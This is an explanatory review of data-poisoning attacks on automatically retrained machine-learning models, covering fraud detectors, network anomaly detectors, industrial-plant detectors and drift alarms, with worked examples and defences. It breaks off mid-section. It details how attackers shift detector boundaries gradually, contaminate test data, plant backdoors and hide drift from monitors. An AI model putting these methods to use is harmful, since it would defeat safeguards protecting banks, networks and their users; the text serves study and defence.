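# Data poisoning of automatically retrained models: how attackers could steer which updates are deployed

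## How automatic retraining works and what an outsider can influence

A machine-learning model learns from past examples to make predictions about new ones. Its accuracy often falls after release because customers change their habits and criminals change their methods. Engineers use the term concept drift for changes over time in the data a model sees, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. The usual remedy is to train a new model on more recent data. Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide to running machine-learning systems, describes companies whose staff carry out every step by hand and release a new version only a couple of times a year. At the next level of automation, software collects fresh data, trains a model, tests it and puts it into service.

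An automatically retrained model learns from whatever data people send it, and some of those people may want it to fail. Data poisoning means manipulating the data a model learns from to change the model. When retraining is automatic, poisoned data may also affect when retraining starts and whether the retrained model reaches users. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical pipeline as open to attack at every phase and lists poisoning during retraining as a separate danger.

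In automatic retraining, the champion is the model now serving users. A challenger is a newly trained model that may replace it, and promotion is the decision to deploy the challenger in its place. The promotion gate is the set of tests a challenger must pass before promotion.

### Traffic, monitoring and the retraining trigger

The example here is a hypothetical bank that scores one million transfers a day with a fraud model and retrains the model about once a week. The attacker is a thief who controls several customers' accounts. The thief can make transfers and see which ones the bank blocks, but has no access to the bank's computers or staff. The bank's procedure follows Google Cloud's guide and KubeDojo's *Drift-Triggered Auto-Retraining Loop*, an online tutorial for engineers. The thief's options at each step are inferred from how the step works, except where researchers have tried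 them. Any fixed order of steps is a simplification, because the stages often run in parallel and feed into one another, according to *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence, 2022), a review of published accounts of deployed systems.

The cycle begins when the bank logs each transfer's amount, recipient and time, along with the model's score and what the bank did next. The thief can choose, within limits, what their own transfers look like. *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, a 2023 study of poisoning attacks on banks by Paladini, Monti and colleagues, points out that a fraudster submits only a few raw attributes, while the detector works with aggregated features, which are summaries of each customer's past behaviour. The thief therefore has to plan a sequence of transfers rather than a single odd one. The thief would need inside access to alter other customers'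 records or the way the bank computes the summaries.

Monitoring software then checks whether recent traffic still resembles the traffic the champion was trained on. It usually includes a drift detector, a program that compares recent data or errors with earlier ones and raises an alarm or flags individual samples when they differ. The comparison includes the thief's transfers along with everyone else's, but the bank sets the alarm threshold.

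A retraining trigger is the event that starts retraining. Three types are common:

- Scheduled retraining starts on a fixed date, such as every night or every Monday. The thief cannot move the date but may guess it and concentrate poisoned transfers shortly before it. For the bank the drawback is delay, since a model that decays on Tuesday stays in service until the next run.
- Drift-triggered retraining starts when a drift detector raises an alarm. It responds sooner, but KubeDojo warns that a marketing campaign or a broken data feed can cause an alarm as well as a real change in customers' behaviour. An outsider with enough traffic may set off the alarm, or may keep each change small enough to avoid it.
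- Accuracy-triggered retraining starts when the champion's measured accuracy falls below a limit. KubeDojo considers this the strongest signal where correct answers arrive quickly, but confirmation of a fraud may take days. The thief can lower measured accuracy with genuine transfers that look fraudulent, because each one produces a false alarm. Frauds that nobody reports have the opposite effect: the bank counts them as correct decisions.

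Until a bank learns which transfers were frauds, it may estimate the model's accuracy from the model's own confidence. KubeDojo recommends such estimates only as an early warning. Transfers that the champion accepts with high confidence would raise the estimate even if they were frauds.

Triggering retraining by date or fixed threshold also causes problems without an attacker. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) describes these triggers as simple but brittle, because a setting that suits one period can start too many or too few runs in another. It proposes instead a program that repeatedly assesses drift, performance and running costs, then either fine-tunes the model or defers retraining.

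Google Cloud places a further check between the trigger and the training run. If incoming data has the wrong form, such as missing fields or unexpected values, the pipeline stops so that staff can investigate. If the form is right but the statistics have shifted, the pipeline retrains. In principle an outsider could exploit either rule, although a bank's payment page would reject most malformed entries before they reached the log. A drift alarm alone will not reveal an attack. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested poisoning against detectors for networks of connected devices and found no clear overlap between drift alarms and the samples whose labels the attacker had flipped. The paper cautions against treating drift as proof of poisoning.

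### Choosing data and training the challenger

Once a run starts, the bank selects logged transfers for training and labels each one as fraud or legitimate. Some labels come from customers' complaints and some from investigators. The bank labels the rest legitimate by default because nobody disputed them. The thief can influence these labels in two ways. A fraud that the champion misses enters the training data as a legitimate transfer unless someone reports it in time. The thief can also move their own money between their own accounts in a pattern that resembles theft. Investigators will correctly clear those transfers, and the next model may learn to accept the pattern.

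The transfers between the thief's own accounts are an example of clean-label poisoning, in which every injected sample is correctly labeled. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines the term more broadly in its taxonomy of attacks, as poisoning in which the attacker does not control the labels. That definition would also cover the missed frauds, since the bank, not the thief, mislabels them.

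Paladini and colleagues tested how an attacker could use missed frauds to poison a bank's fraud detector. They added synthetic frauds to two sets of real, legitimate bank transactions. Their attacker trains a stand-in for the bank's detector, uses it to find fraudulent transfers that are likely to pass, and submits those. When the real detector accepts them, the bank adds them to its training data as legitimate. The next update shifts the model's boundary between fraud and ordinary payments in the attacker's favour, and the attacker can then try larger sums.

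Other researchers doubt that fraudsters could do this in practice. In *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023), Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, one of them at the payment company Worldline, argue that production systems process too many transactions for even numerous fraudsters to affect training. Simple arithmetic supports them for broad attacks, since a thief who makes 200 transfers a day at the hypothetical bank supplies only 0.02% of its data. But the same transfers may make up a much larger share of a single customer's record. If a customer makes ten transfers a month and the thief makes five more in that person's name, a third of the month's history is fraudulent. Paladini and colleagues exploit this difference with frauds that imitate each victim's habits and degrade the detector only for the victims. Their experiment used artificial frauds, but it is better evidence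 about narrow attacks than the argument by Lunghi and colleagues, who offer no measurements on this point.

The thief cannot access the training step itself, because the learning algorithm, its settings and the resulting parameters sit on the bank's servers. Xiong and colleagues rank an attacker's access to data, in increasing order, as reading, injection, modification and logic corruption. An outsider who only sends traffic can inject data.

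### Tests, promotion and rollback

The challenger now reaches the promotion gate. Google Cloud recommends promoting it only if it outperforms the current model on test data and performs consistently across segments such as regions. The reliability of this check depends largely on where the test data comes from. A trusted holdout set is test data that the bank keeps out of training and out of outsiders' reach. If the bank instead sets aside a random share of recent transfers, the test data will include some of the thief's transfers.

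Contaminated test data may favour the champion. Suppose the test set holds 10,000 transfers, of which 20 are unreported frauds labelled "legitimate". The champion passed all 20 when they happened, so they count as 20 correct answers. A better challenger recognises 15 of them as fraud, and these count as 15 false alarms. If that challenger makes ten fewer errors than the champion on the rest of the set, it still has five more recorded errors overall, and the bank keeps the weaker model. Transfers between the thief's own accounts can favour the challenger instead. If the champion flagged them and investigators cleared them, a challenger that has learned to accept them will score better than the champion. A trusted holdout set avoids both problems, but as it ages it becomes a poor guide to new kinds of fraud.

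The bank usually tests a challenger that passes on live traffic before fully releasing it. It may run the challenger in the background and compare its answers with the champion's, give it a small share of transfers, or run an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to one of two versions and compares the results. The thief is one of those users and contributes to the results, but only someone with inside access can choose who sees which version or which results count.

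Software, staff or both then decide whether to promote the new model. KubeDojo advises separate controls for starting a training run, registering a challenger, giving it traffic and taking traffic away, so that no single service holds them all. The thief cannot operate any of these controls and can only affect the measurements on which the decisions are based.

If the new champion performs badly, the bank can return to the previous one, and Google Cloud's design stores a pointer to it for that purpose. An outsider might trigger such a rollback by making a sound model look bad in its first hours. A rollback doesn't change the training data, so the next challenger may learn from the poisoned samples again unless the bank finds and removes them.

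### What an attacker may want

In a pipeline of this kind an attacker may pursue four aims:

- Get a harmful challenger promoted. The thief wants a model that accepts certain frauds. The challenger has to learn the weakness and still pass the gate, which makes this the most demanding of the aims.
- Block a good challenger. A thief who has found a way past the champion profits from every week the bank keeps it. Contaminated test data or poor results in the live comparison may be enough.
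- Force needless retraining. Each run costs computing time and staff attention, and it gives new poison a way in. KubeDojo warns that, without protection against duplicate alarms, one incident can launch a dozen expensive training runs.
- Prevent needed retraining. The attacker keeps the drift detector quiet, or measured accuracy high, while the champion goes out of date.

An attacker can keep the champion in place by blocking a challenger or preventing retraining. Neither requires teaching a model anything, so both may require less knowledge of the training process. Forcing a run may also help an attacker who wants a harmful challenger promoted but does not know the schedule, because it sets when the bank will next retrain on its traffic.

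### Types of poisoning and what attackers know

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts poisoning by its effect on the model. Indiscriminate poisoning lowers accuracy on inputs in general. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, reports an experiment on insurance claims in which flipping 5% of the training labels cut recall, the share of frauds the model catches, from 88% to 47%. The attacker in that experiment could change labels, which a bank's customer cannot do. NIST notes that monitoring standard performance metrics usually detects such attacks, so a gate with clean test data would probably reject the challenger, which would suit a thief who wants to keep the existing champion.

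Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers on only a small set of inputs. In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) mounted an attack with this aim on a detector that retrains periodically. The detector predicts a plant's sensor readings and raises an alarm when the actual readings stay too far from the prediction. The attacker controls one or more sensors and wants the detector to raise no alarm at a planned false reading, such as a low water level for a full tank.

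Only readings that raise no alarm enter the detector's training data, so the attacker has to move gradually. The researchers treat this as an optimisation problem in which the attacker chooses poison samples that minimise the retrained detector's prediction error on the planned attack. Neither the poison nor a validation set of normal readings may raise an alarm. One of their algorithms tests a false reading against the current detector. If the reading raises an alarm, the algorithm adds the last acceptable value to the poison and continues from there in smaller steps. The attack worked on both synthetic and real plant data. The condition on normal readings resembles a promotion gate, because the poisoned detector must still work for everything except the planned attack.

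A backdoor is behaviour a model shows only when an input contains a pattern the attacker chose. In the earliest example that NIST cites, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, and the trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to the attacker's chosen class. At the hypothetical bank, the pattern might be an unusual phrase in the payment reference. NIST observes that a backdoor attack requires control over both training data and later inputs, and a customer who makes transfers before and after retraining has some control over both. The holdout test will not reveal the backdoor if no transfer in the holdout set contains the phrase.

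How well these attacks work depends on what the attacker knows. NIST distinguishes white-box attacks, where the attacker knows the whole system, from black-box attacks, where the attacker knows little or nothing beyond what ordinary use reveals, with gray-box attacks in between. Much of the research assumes a well-informed attacker. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) assumes the attacker knows the current model and dataset. It measures the attacker's power by how many training rounds they can poison, how much poison goes into each, and whether the poison shifts the data in one direction or only adds scatter. Cinà and colleagues defend the white-box assumption as a worst case useful for testing defences, but concede that it does not always match practice.

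Paladini and colleagues compared attackers with different levels of knowledge about the bank's system. The attacker with full knowledge went unnoticed and stole up to a million euros from thirty victims. When the attacker had partial or no knowledge, the bank detected the attacks between 55% and 91% of the time. Those attacks still lasted up to a couple of months, and the average sum stolen ranged from €41,995 to €388,342 depending on the setting.

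The standard categories of attacker knowledge cover the model and its data. An attacker on a retraining pipeline would also benefit from knowing when the bank retrains, which tests make up the gate and by what margin a challenger must win. Kravchik and colleagues assume that their attacker knows the retraining frequency, on the grounds that state-sponsored groups have been involved in attacks on industrial plants. An attacker without that knowledge could estimate the longest likely interval between retraining runs and space the poison further apart than that. The detector would then retrain on each step before the next one arrived, but the attack would take longer.

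### How direct the evidence is

Two searches of the preprint archive arXiv found no study that measured promotion decisions in a complete champion-challenger pipeline under attack. The studies they did find are about single stages or short stretches of the pipeline. The searches did not cover the wider web or news reports.

Paladini and colleagues' study comes closest to the hypothetical bank, since it tracks how missed frauds affect the next model and varies how often the bank retrains. However, its main results are the sums stolen and frauds detected, not whether a challenger model replaces the champion. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) examines a malware classifier that retrains on the samples it ranks as most drifted, so an attacker can get samples into the training set by making them look unusual. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks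 on Real-time Data* (2021) describes updates that keep a model's accuracy within a reasonable range until a later batch of data makes it drop suddenly. An accuracy test during the preparatory phase could miss that attack, though the paper studies a model that learns continuously under a monitor, without a separate challenger.

Reports from deployed systems are less detailed. Cinà and colleagues cite two cases in which outsiders changed a working system by supplying it with data. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned offensive statements from its users, and a group of extremists submitted mislabelled pictures of portable ovens to corrupt Google's image search. Neither account mentions a promotion gate.

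It would be risky to predict a whole pipeline's behavior from these results, because later stages can undo earlier damage. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) observed this in language models, which developers train in successive stages. Poisoning 2% of the data in an early stage planted a backdoor, but its effect faded in later training when the reward model, which scores the language model's answers, was trained on clean data. The effect persisted when 5% of the reward model's data was also poisoned.

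## A network anomaly detector retrained every week

The hypothetical bank tests each challenger before promoting it, but simpler systems retrain on a fixed schedule and deploy the new model without comparing it with the old one. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack on a detector of this kind. The detector looks for unusual surges in traffic on a backbone network, which connects an internet provider's regional hubs. The attacker wants to send a denial-of-service attack, a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm a victim, across the backbone without raising an alarm. Nelson's doctoral thesis, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), describes the experiments more fully. He assumes that the detector retrains every week.

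### How the detector models normal traffic

The researchers used traffic records from Abilene, a US research network with 12 hubs. The records give the volume on each of 54 links every five minutes, so a week contains 2,016 measurements. Each measurement is a list of 54 numbers, or a point in 54-dimensional space.

The points are spread unevenly through that space. Abilene has 144 flows, each consisting of all the traffic that enters the network at one hub and leaves at another. A few large flows dominate, so the volumes on many links rise and fall together. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds such patterns. It subtracts the average from every measurement and finds the direction along which the measurements vary most. It then finds the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. In Abilene, four directions capture most of the variation, and together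 they form the normal subspace.

The detector splits each new measurement into three parts:

measurement = average + normal part + residual

The normal part is whatever the four directions can reproduce, and the residual is the rest. The detector raises an alarm if the squared length of the residual exceeds a threshold. A flood adds the same volume to every link on its route, and four directions learned from clean data usually cannot reproduce that pattern. Nelson calculated how much the residual grows for each unit of traffic added to a flow. For 99% of flows, it typically grew by more than one unit. The main exceptions were the two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles, where an attacker could hide a flood without any poisoning.

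### How added traffic bends the model

To hide a flood on a network flow, the attacker sends extra traffic, called chaff, along the same route during the week before. The volume of chaff varies widely from one five-minute interval to the next. PCA builds the normal subspace from the directions of greatest variance, so the chaff tilts it towards the poisoned flow. The flood then falls partly within that subspace and leaves a smaller residual.

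Suppose the flood's direction is at right angles to the normal subspace before the poisoning, so the whole flood appears in the residual. If the poisoning reduces the angle to 30 degrees, only half the flood's length remains in the residual, because the sine of 30 degrees is 0.5. If the threshold stays the same, the attacker can send twice as much traffic before triggering the alarm.

The attacker Nelson considers controls either a router at one hub or some of the customer computers that connect through it. Only the second kind of attacker resembles the outsider who just sends traffic. In both cases the attacker can add traffic but cannot delay or discard anyone else's.

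Rubinstein and colleagues compared two ways of timing the chaff. The simpler one adds either nothing or a fixed amount, at random. The other, Add-More-If-Bigger, adds chaff when the link is busier than average, and adds more the busier it is. The attacker needs to know the current volume on the link, which the network's monitoring reports may reveal. The formula for the variance of a sum suggests why the extra knowledge helps:

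variance(traffic + chaff) = variance(traffic) + variance(chaff) + 2 × covariance(traffic, chaff)

Random chaff has no systematic relation to the traffic, so the covariance between the two is close to zero. Chaff that peaks when the traffic peaks has a positive covariance with it, which adds variance.

When trained on clean data, the detector missed 4% of floods. Add-More-If-Bigger doubled that rate by adding an average of 4% to the traffic on the links along the poisoned flow. When the average increase was 10%, the detector missed 24%. Nelson's thesis reports a somewhat larger increase for the same method and volume, from 3.67% to 28%. He trained the detector on one poisoned week from August 2004, then simulated a flood on each of the 144 flows in every five-minute interval of the following week. He chose the two weeks in which the clean detector performed best. He added the chaff and the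 floods to recorded traffic, so the experiment does not show whether a network's staff would have noticed the attack.

Neither obvious adjustment to the detector helps much. Moving the alarm threshold trades missed floods against false alarms, but with 20% chaff the detector was close to random guessing at any threshold. Rubinstein and colleagues also found that using more than four directions did not protect it.

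Nelson also considered an unrealistically powerful attacker who knows the past and future traffic on every link and can add chaff anywhere. This attacker evaded detection 38% of the time with 10% chaff and more than 90% of the time with 30%. Although the attacker could add chaff anywhere, the best strategy in Nelson's simplified analysis was to put it all on the target flow's own links. An attacker confined to that flow therefore has less information but can still add chaff in the best place.

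### The Boiling Frog attack

Adding 30% to a flow's traffic in one week would probably attract attention. The Boiling Frog attack spreads the poisoning over several retraining periods. Its name comes from the folk tale of a frog that stays in a pot because the water heats slowly. In Nelson's version the attack runs as follows:

1. The detector trains on a week of clean traffic.
2. The attacker adds a small amount of chaff during the next week. At the end of that week the system removes every measurement that the current detector flagged, and trains a new detector on the rest.
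3. Each week the attacker multiplies the chaff by a fixed factor, such as 1.05. The current detector has already trained on the previous dose, so it flags little of the new one.
4. In the final week the attacker stops adding chaff and sends the flood.

Removing flagged measurements is a sensible precaution that may well stop a large amount of poisoned data arriving all at once. It fails against gradual poisoning because the detector that screens the new data was trained on the previous week's poisoned data.

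Rubinstein and colleagues report that increasing traffic volume by 5% from week to week gives the attacker a 50% chance of evasion after three weeks. If the 5% refers to all traffic on the links, three increases compound to about 16%, which is more than the 10% used in the one-week attack. The gradual approach helps the attacker because no week looks very different from the one before, and such slow change may also escape a drift alarm.

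Nelson tested weekly growth factors between 1.01 and 1.15. Faster schedules substantially raised the rate of missed floods within a few weeks, while slower ones took many weeks to reach the same level but were harder to notice. The same group's *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009) reports that a moderately longer attack needs much less chaff. The attacker has to know the target far in advance, and Nelson suggests events with a fixed date, such as an election or the Super Bowl.

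### The ANTIDOTE defence

PCA is easy to poison because the variance it maximises depends on squared distances from the mean, so a few extreme values can dominate it. ANTIDOTE, Nelson and his colleagues' defence, replaces variance with a measure of spread based on medians. The median absolute deviation is the median distance of the values from their own median. For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, it is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.6. If the 5 becomes 100, the standard deviation rises to about 44, but the median absolute deviation is still 1. An attacker would have to control half the data to make the median absolute deviation arbitrarily large.

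ANTIDOTE searches for the directions in which this more robust measure is greatest. There is no efficient formula for these directions, so it uses PCA-Grid, an existing algorithm that tries a range of angles and narrows the search around the best one. The original alarm threshold was calculated as if residuals followed a normal distribution, but the researchers found more large residuals than that distribution would produce. ANTIDOTE instead sets the threshold using a Laplace distribution, which allows for more extreme values and is also fitted using medians.

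In one-week attacks, ANTIDOTE roughly halved the attacker's chance of evasion at any given level of chaff. At 10% chaff, its balance between missed floods and false alarms stayed close to that on clean data, whereas the original detector's became much worse. ANTIDOTE performed slightly worse than the original detector when there was no poisoning, a difference Nelson considers insignificant, but at 5% chaff it was already better on average.

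The halving may overstate how well ANTIDOTE protects against an attacker who knows about it, because Nelson did not optimise an attack against ANTIDOTE as he did against ordinary PCA. His most powerful attacker used chaff optimised against PCA, and that chaff was the least effective against ANTIDOTE. Random chaff worked better because it shifts about half of the measurements by a constant amount, which leaves two clusters that are hard to tell apart.

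### How memory length changes the cost of an attack

Each weekly detector learns only from the previous week, so the attacker never has to outweigh older, clean data. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how much this kind of forgetting helps an attacker. Their detector, which is simpler than the PCA one, flags any new point that lies farther than a fixed radius from the mean of its training points. It updates the mean after every point instead of once a week.

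The attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious point outside the radius. Every poison point has to lie within the radius, or the detector will flag it. Kloft and Laskov prove that the best place for a poison point is exactly at the radius, on the line from the mean towards the malicious point. The update then moves the mean slightly in that direction, so the attacker can place the next point slightly farther out. This is the Boiling Frog attack with one poison point added each week.

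Let D be the distance the mean has moved towards the malicious point, measured in radii, and let n be the number of points at the start. If the detector keeps all its data, the i-th poison point updates the mean like this:

new mean = old mean + (poison point − old mean) / (n + i)

The poison point is always one radius from the old mean, so step i adds 1/(n + i) to D. The first i steps add at most ln(1 + i/n) in total, so the attacker needs at least n(e^D − 1) points. Nelson and Joseph had already shown in 2006 that the number of points needed grows exponentially with D in this case.

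A detector that has to follow drift may instead give every new point the same weight, 1/n. Each poison point then adds 1/n to D, and the attacker needs only nD points.

Suppose the detector starts with 1,000 points, the attacker supplies every new point, and the malicious point requires a shift of five radii. If the detector keeps all its data, the formula gives 1,000 × (e^5 − 1), or about 147,400 points, and adding up the individual steps gives about 147,500. If each new point instead has a fixed weight of 1/1,000, the attacker needs 5,000 points, roughly one-thirtieth as many.

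In both cases, the attacker has to dilute the original 1,000 points to about 0.7% of the weight in the mean. If the detector keeps every point, the attacker can do that only by outnumbering the original ones. With a fixed weight, every update reduces the original points' influence by a thousandth, whatever the attacker has sent before.

Memory length matters much less if the malicious point is close to the boundary. For a shift of 0.18 radii, the attacker needs about 197 points against the detector that keeps everything and 180 against the one with fixed weights.

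Keeping all the data also has a serious drawback, since a mean that includes years of old points can hardly follow legitimate change. Kloft and Laskov therefore examined detectors that keep a fixed number of points and discard one whenever a new one arrives. If the detector discards the oldest point, or one at random, the number of points the attacker must send is still proportional to nD. In simulations, the attack also advanced at a steady rate when the detector discarded the old point nearest to the new one, although this rule seems safer because it preserves variety. The attack advanced faster when the data had more dimensions. Kloft and Laskov suggest a large window as a compromise. Doubling the window doubles the number of points the attacker must send, but the detector takes longer to adapt.

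### When the attacker controls only part of the traffic

An attacker who supplies every new point is a worst case. Kloft and Laskov also analysed the detector with fixed weights when the attacker supplies only a fraction ν of the new points and genuine users supply the rest. Each poison point still pushes the mean forward by 1/n of a radius. When the mean has shifted by D radii, each genuine point pulls it back by D/n of a radius on average, so the pull gets stronger as the mean moves away. The two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so the expected shift never exceeds ν/(1 − ν) radii, however long the attack continues.

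| Attacker's share of new points | Largest expected shift, in radii |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.11 |
| 15% | 0.18 |
| 33% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 83% | 5.00 |

To move the mean by five radii, as in the worked example, the attacker would have to supply five-sixths of the traffic. A long memory only delays an attacker who controls all the traffic, but limiting the attacker's share can make the attack impossible. If the hypothetical bank used one such detector for all transfers, the thief, who makes 0.02% of them, could shift the mean by at most 0.0002 radii. If it used a separate detector for each customer, a thief who made a third of one customer's transfers could shift that customer's mean by half a radius.

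The limit depends on two assumptions that may fail in practice. One is that the detector accepts every genuine point. Once the mean has moved, some genuine points fall outside the radius and no longer pull it back. Kloft and Laskov deal with this by limiting the false-alarm rate to a fraction α. If false alarms exceed the limit, the system restores a safe earlier state and stops updating. The expected shift is then at most

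(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

If an attacker controls 5% of the traffic and the false-alarm limit is 0.5%, the bound rises only from 0.053 to 0.058 radii. However, the safeguard might let an attacker keep an outdated model in service by pushing false alarms over the limit, because the system would then stop learning.

The other assumption is that the average of genuine traffic stays the same. If it drifts towards the malicious point, the mean could go beyond the limit.

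Kloft and Laskov tested their results on 2,950 real web requests and 20 types of attack on web servers. When the attacker controlled all new data, every attack succeeded after replacing at most 35% of a 250-point training set. For an attacker with partial control, they calculated the share of traffic each attack would need. The attacks lay between 0.06 and 0.18 radii outside the boundary, and the required shares ranged from about 5.5% to 15%. They simulated one attack with a predicted minimum share of 15.2%, and it failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. A share of that size would be hard to generate on a busy website but fairly easy on a quiet one.

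### Poisoning detectors in industrial plants

A network's traffic can take almost any pattern, but physical laws constrain the sensor readings in an industrial plant. If a tank's inflow exceeds its outflow, the water level must rise. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) asked whether these constraints make a plant's detector harder to poison. Their detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the readings and then tries to reconstruct them. A large reconstruction error raises an alarm. As in their later work with Biggio, the attacker falsifies sensor readings and knows the detector in full, which is far more access than an ordinary outsider has.

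The data came from a small water treatment plant built for research in Singapore, where other researchers had recorded a series of attacks. Kravchik and Shabtai selected ten in which the attacker falsified a sensor's readings. They could not hide any of the ten at its original size, but four got past the detector after they reduced the size. One of the four needed no poisoning because its error was already below the alarm threshold of 0.2. When they lowered the threshold to 0.1, they could not poison the detector to accept that attack. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped the other three.

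They concluded that such detectors are hard to manipulate, and suggested that this might be because physical signals are strongly related. Many of the recorded attacks were also extreme. In one, the false water level was 1.8 on a scale where 1 was the highest value in the training data.

Kravchik and colleagues got very different results when they later tried seven attacks from the same plant. The simpler of their two methods, which moves the false readings towards the planned attack in steps, hid six of the attacks at every setting tested. It hid the seventh only when the detector examined readings in sequences of two, the shortest length. The successful attacks needed between one and 39 poison samples. Two of them used the same four signals that had prevented poisoning in the earlier paper, so the extra sensors cannot have been a reliable defence.

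Several changes in the experiment could explain the reversal. For the later paper, the researchers simulated attacks by altering clean data, because the recordings did not show what the true readings would have been during an attack. They also scaled the signals and measured the size of an attack differently. The two papers do not show which change mattered most, but the later results show that the resistance in the first paper was not a general property of autoencoders.

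In the later experiments on artificial signals, an attacker with unlimited time could make the detector accept almost any planned reading, but often still needed several times as much poison as there was original training data. The researchers point out that normal drift in a real plant could undo the poisoning before the attacker had finished. The first paper had also found that the amount of poison needed grew almost in proportion to the size of the training set, the same relation Kloft and Laskov derived for a detector with a fixed window. For the plant data, Kravchik and Shabtai used a training set only ten times as long as the attack, partly to save computing time. A detector that retrained on a longer history would probably have required more poison.

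Kravchik and colleagues found that examining longer sequences of readings and lowering the alarm threshold both made poisoning harder. On the plant data, the threshold could fall from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms, so the default setting had made poisoning easier than necessary. But at a threshold of 0.1, the simpler method still hid two of the three attacks they tested, whatever the sequence length.

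## Drift alarms that can be silenced or set off

The network detector retrained every week, whether or not its traffic had changed. Many pipelines instead wait for a drift alarm before retraining. An attacker may want to silence that alarm or set it off, and researchers have studied both.

### How drift detectors decide

Window detectors compare a reference window of older samples with a window of recent ones. The reference window may stay fixed, grow as data arrives, or slide forward just behind the recent window. A statistical test on the two windows gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the data had not changed. The detector raises an alarm when the p-value falls below a threshold. The test doesn't require correct answers, so a bank could run it on today's transfers without waiting for fraud reports.

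Error-rate detectors watch the model's mistakes, so they do need correct answers. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) reviews and tests 15 methods of this kind. Three of the best known are:

- Drift Detection Method (DDM) tracks the error rate and its standard deviation, and treats a significant rise as drift. Suppose a model has been wrong on 5% of 1,000 samples. Chance gives that rate a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, so a detector that tolerates three standard deviations would raise an alarm at about 7%.
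- Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) measures the number of samples between one error and the next. It reacts better than DDM to slow changes and worse to sudden ones.
- Adaptive Windowing (ADWIN) keeps a window that lengthens while the data is stable. It raises an alarm when the average of the newer part differs too much from the average of the older part. To monitor a model, it can average the errors, counting 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

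Drift detectors often give two signals, a warning and a drift signal (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020, *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*). After a warning, the system saves recent samples and trains a new classifier on them in the background. After a drift signal, the new classifier replaces the old one without being tested first.

Detectors also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring with several detectors. The population stability index, which compares how samples are spread over a set of ranges, often gave false alarms when a batch held fewer than about 200 samples. Using a stricter threshold to account for the number of tests reduced false alarms but often made the detectors less sensitive.

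*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) counts the first alarm within a set number of samples after a real change as true, further alarms in that period as repeats, and alarms outside it as false. The benchmark separates repeats to avoid penalising a detector unfairly, but a pipeline that retrains at every alarm would also retrain at each repeat.

### Changes that a window comparison cannot find

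A window detector pools the samples in each window, so it loses the order in which they arrived. In *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025) worked out exactly which changes the detector misses as a result. They call a stream that contains such a change a "drift adversarial".

Suppose a detector compares adjacent windows of four samples and moves forward one sample at a time. P stands for a domestic transfer and Q for a transfer abroad, and the traffic repeats the pattern P, P, Q, Q:

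| Samples | Older window | Newer window |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | P P Q Q | P P Q Q |
| 2–9 | P Q Q P | P Q Q P |
| 3–10 | Q Q P P | Q Q P P |
| 4–11 | Q P P Q | Q P P Q |

The traffic keeps changing, but every window holds two samples of each kind, so the comparison never detects a difference. Windows of three samples would reveal the pattern, because samples 2–4 are P, Q, Q and samples 5–7 are P, P, Q.

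The theorem generalises this example. Let S be any set of possible samples, such as all transfers above €1,000, and let D_t(S) be the probability that a sample arriving at time t belongs to S. Let P_T(W) be the probability that a sample arrives during window W. The detector misses the drift if and only if, for every S and every pair of windows W₁ and W₂ that it compares,

P_T(W₂) × ∫ over W₁ of D_t(S) dP_T(t) = P_T(W₁) × ∫ over W₂ of D_t(S) dP_T(t)

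Dividing both sides by P_T(W₁) × P_T(W₂) turns this into the statement that the average probability of S is the same in both windows. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a distance measure that is zero only when two distributions are identical. Under those assumptions, a better statistical test would not remove the blind spots, because they depend only on the choice of windows.

Hinder and colleagues derived the blind spots for three common designs that update after every sample:

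| Reference window | Changes the detector misses |
|---|---|
| Slides just behind the recent window | Patterns that repeat once per window length |
| Fixed | Patterns that begin after the reference period, repeat once per window length and have the same average as the reference |
| Grows as data arrives | Changes within the initial reference period, if the data afterwards stays constant at that period's average |

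A detector that updates only after each chunk of data is weaker still, since any change can hide inside a chunk.

These conditions restrict an attacker more than they may seem to. If the first eight samples in the example had all been P, the ninth and every later sample would also have to be P to keep the windows equal. An attacker therefore cannot start a perfectly hidden pattern after two full windows of unchanging traffic. A fixed reference is easier to exploit. If normal traffic is a random half-and-half mix, an attacker who controls its order could later arrange it in alternating blocks without changing any window's average.

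In either case, the attacker can change the mix by no more than their own share of the traffic. The thief at the hypothetical bank, with 0.02% of transfers, could do almost nothing this way. But a real detector has a threshold above zero, so it may also miss small steps like those in the Boiling Frog attack.

#### The 500-run test

Hinder and colleagues construct finite streams that escape detection by writing one equation for each pair of windows. In the example, the first equation requires the average of samples 1–4 to equal the average of samples 5–8. Solving all the equations together gives each sample's probability of coming from P rather than Q.

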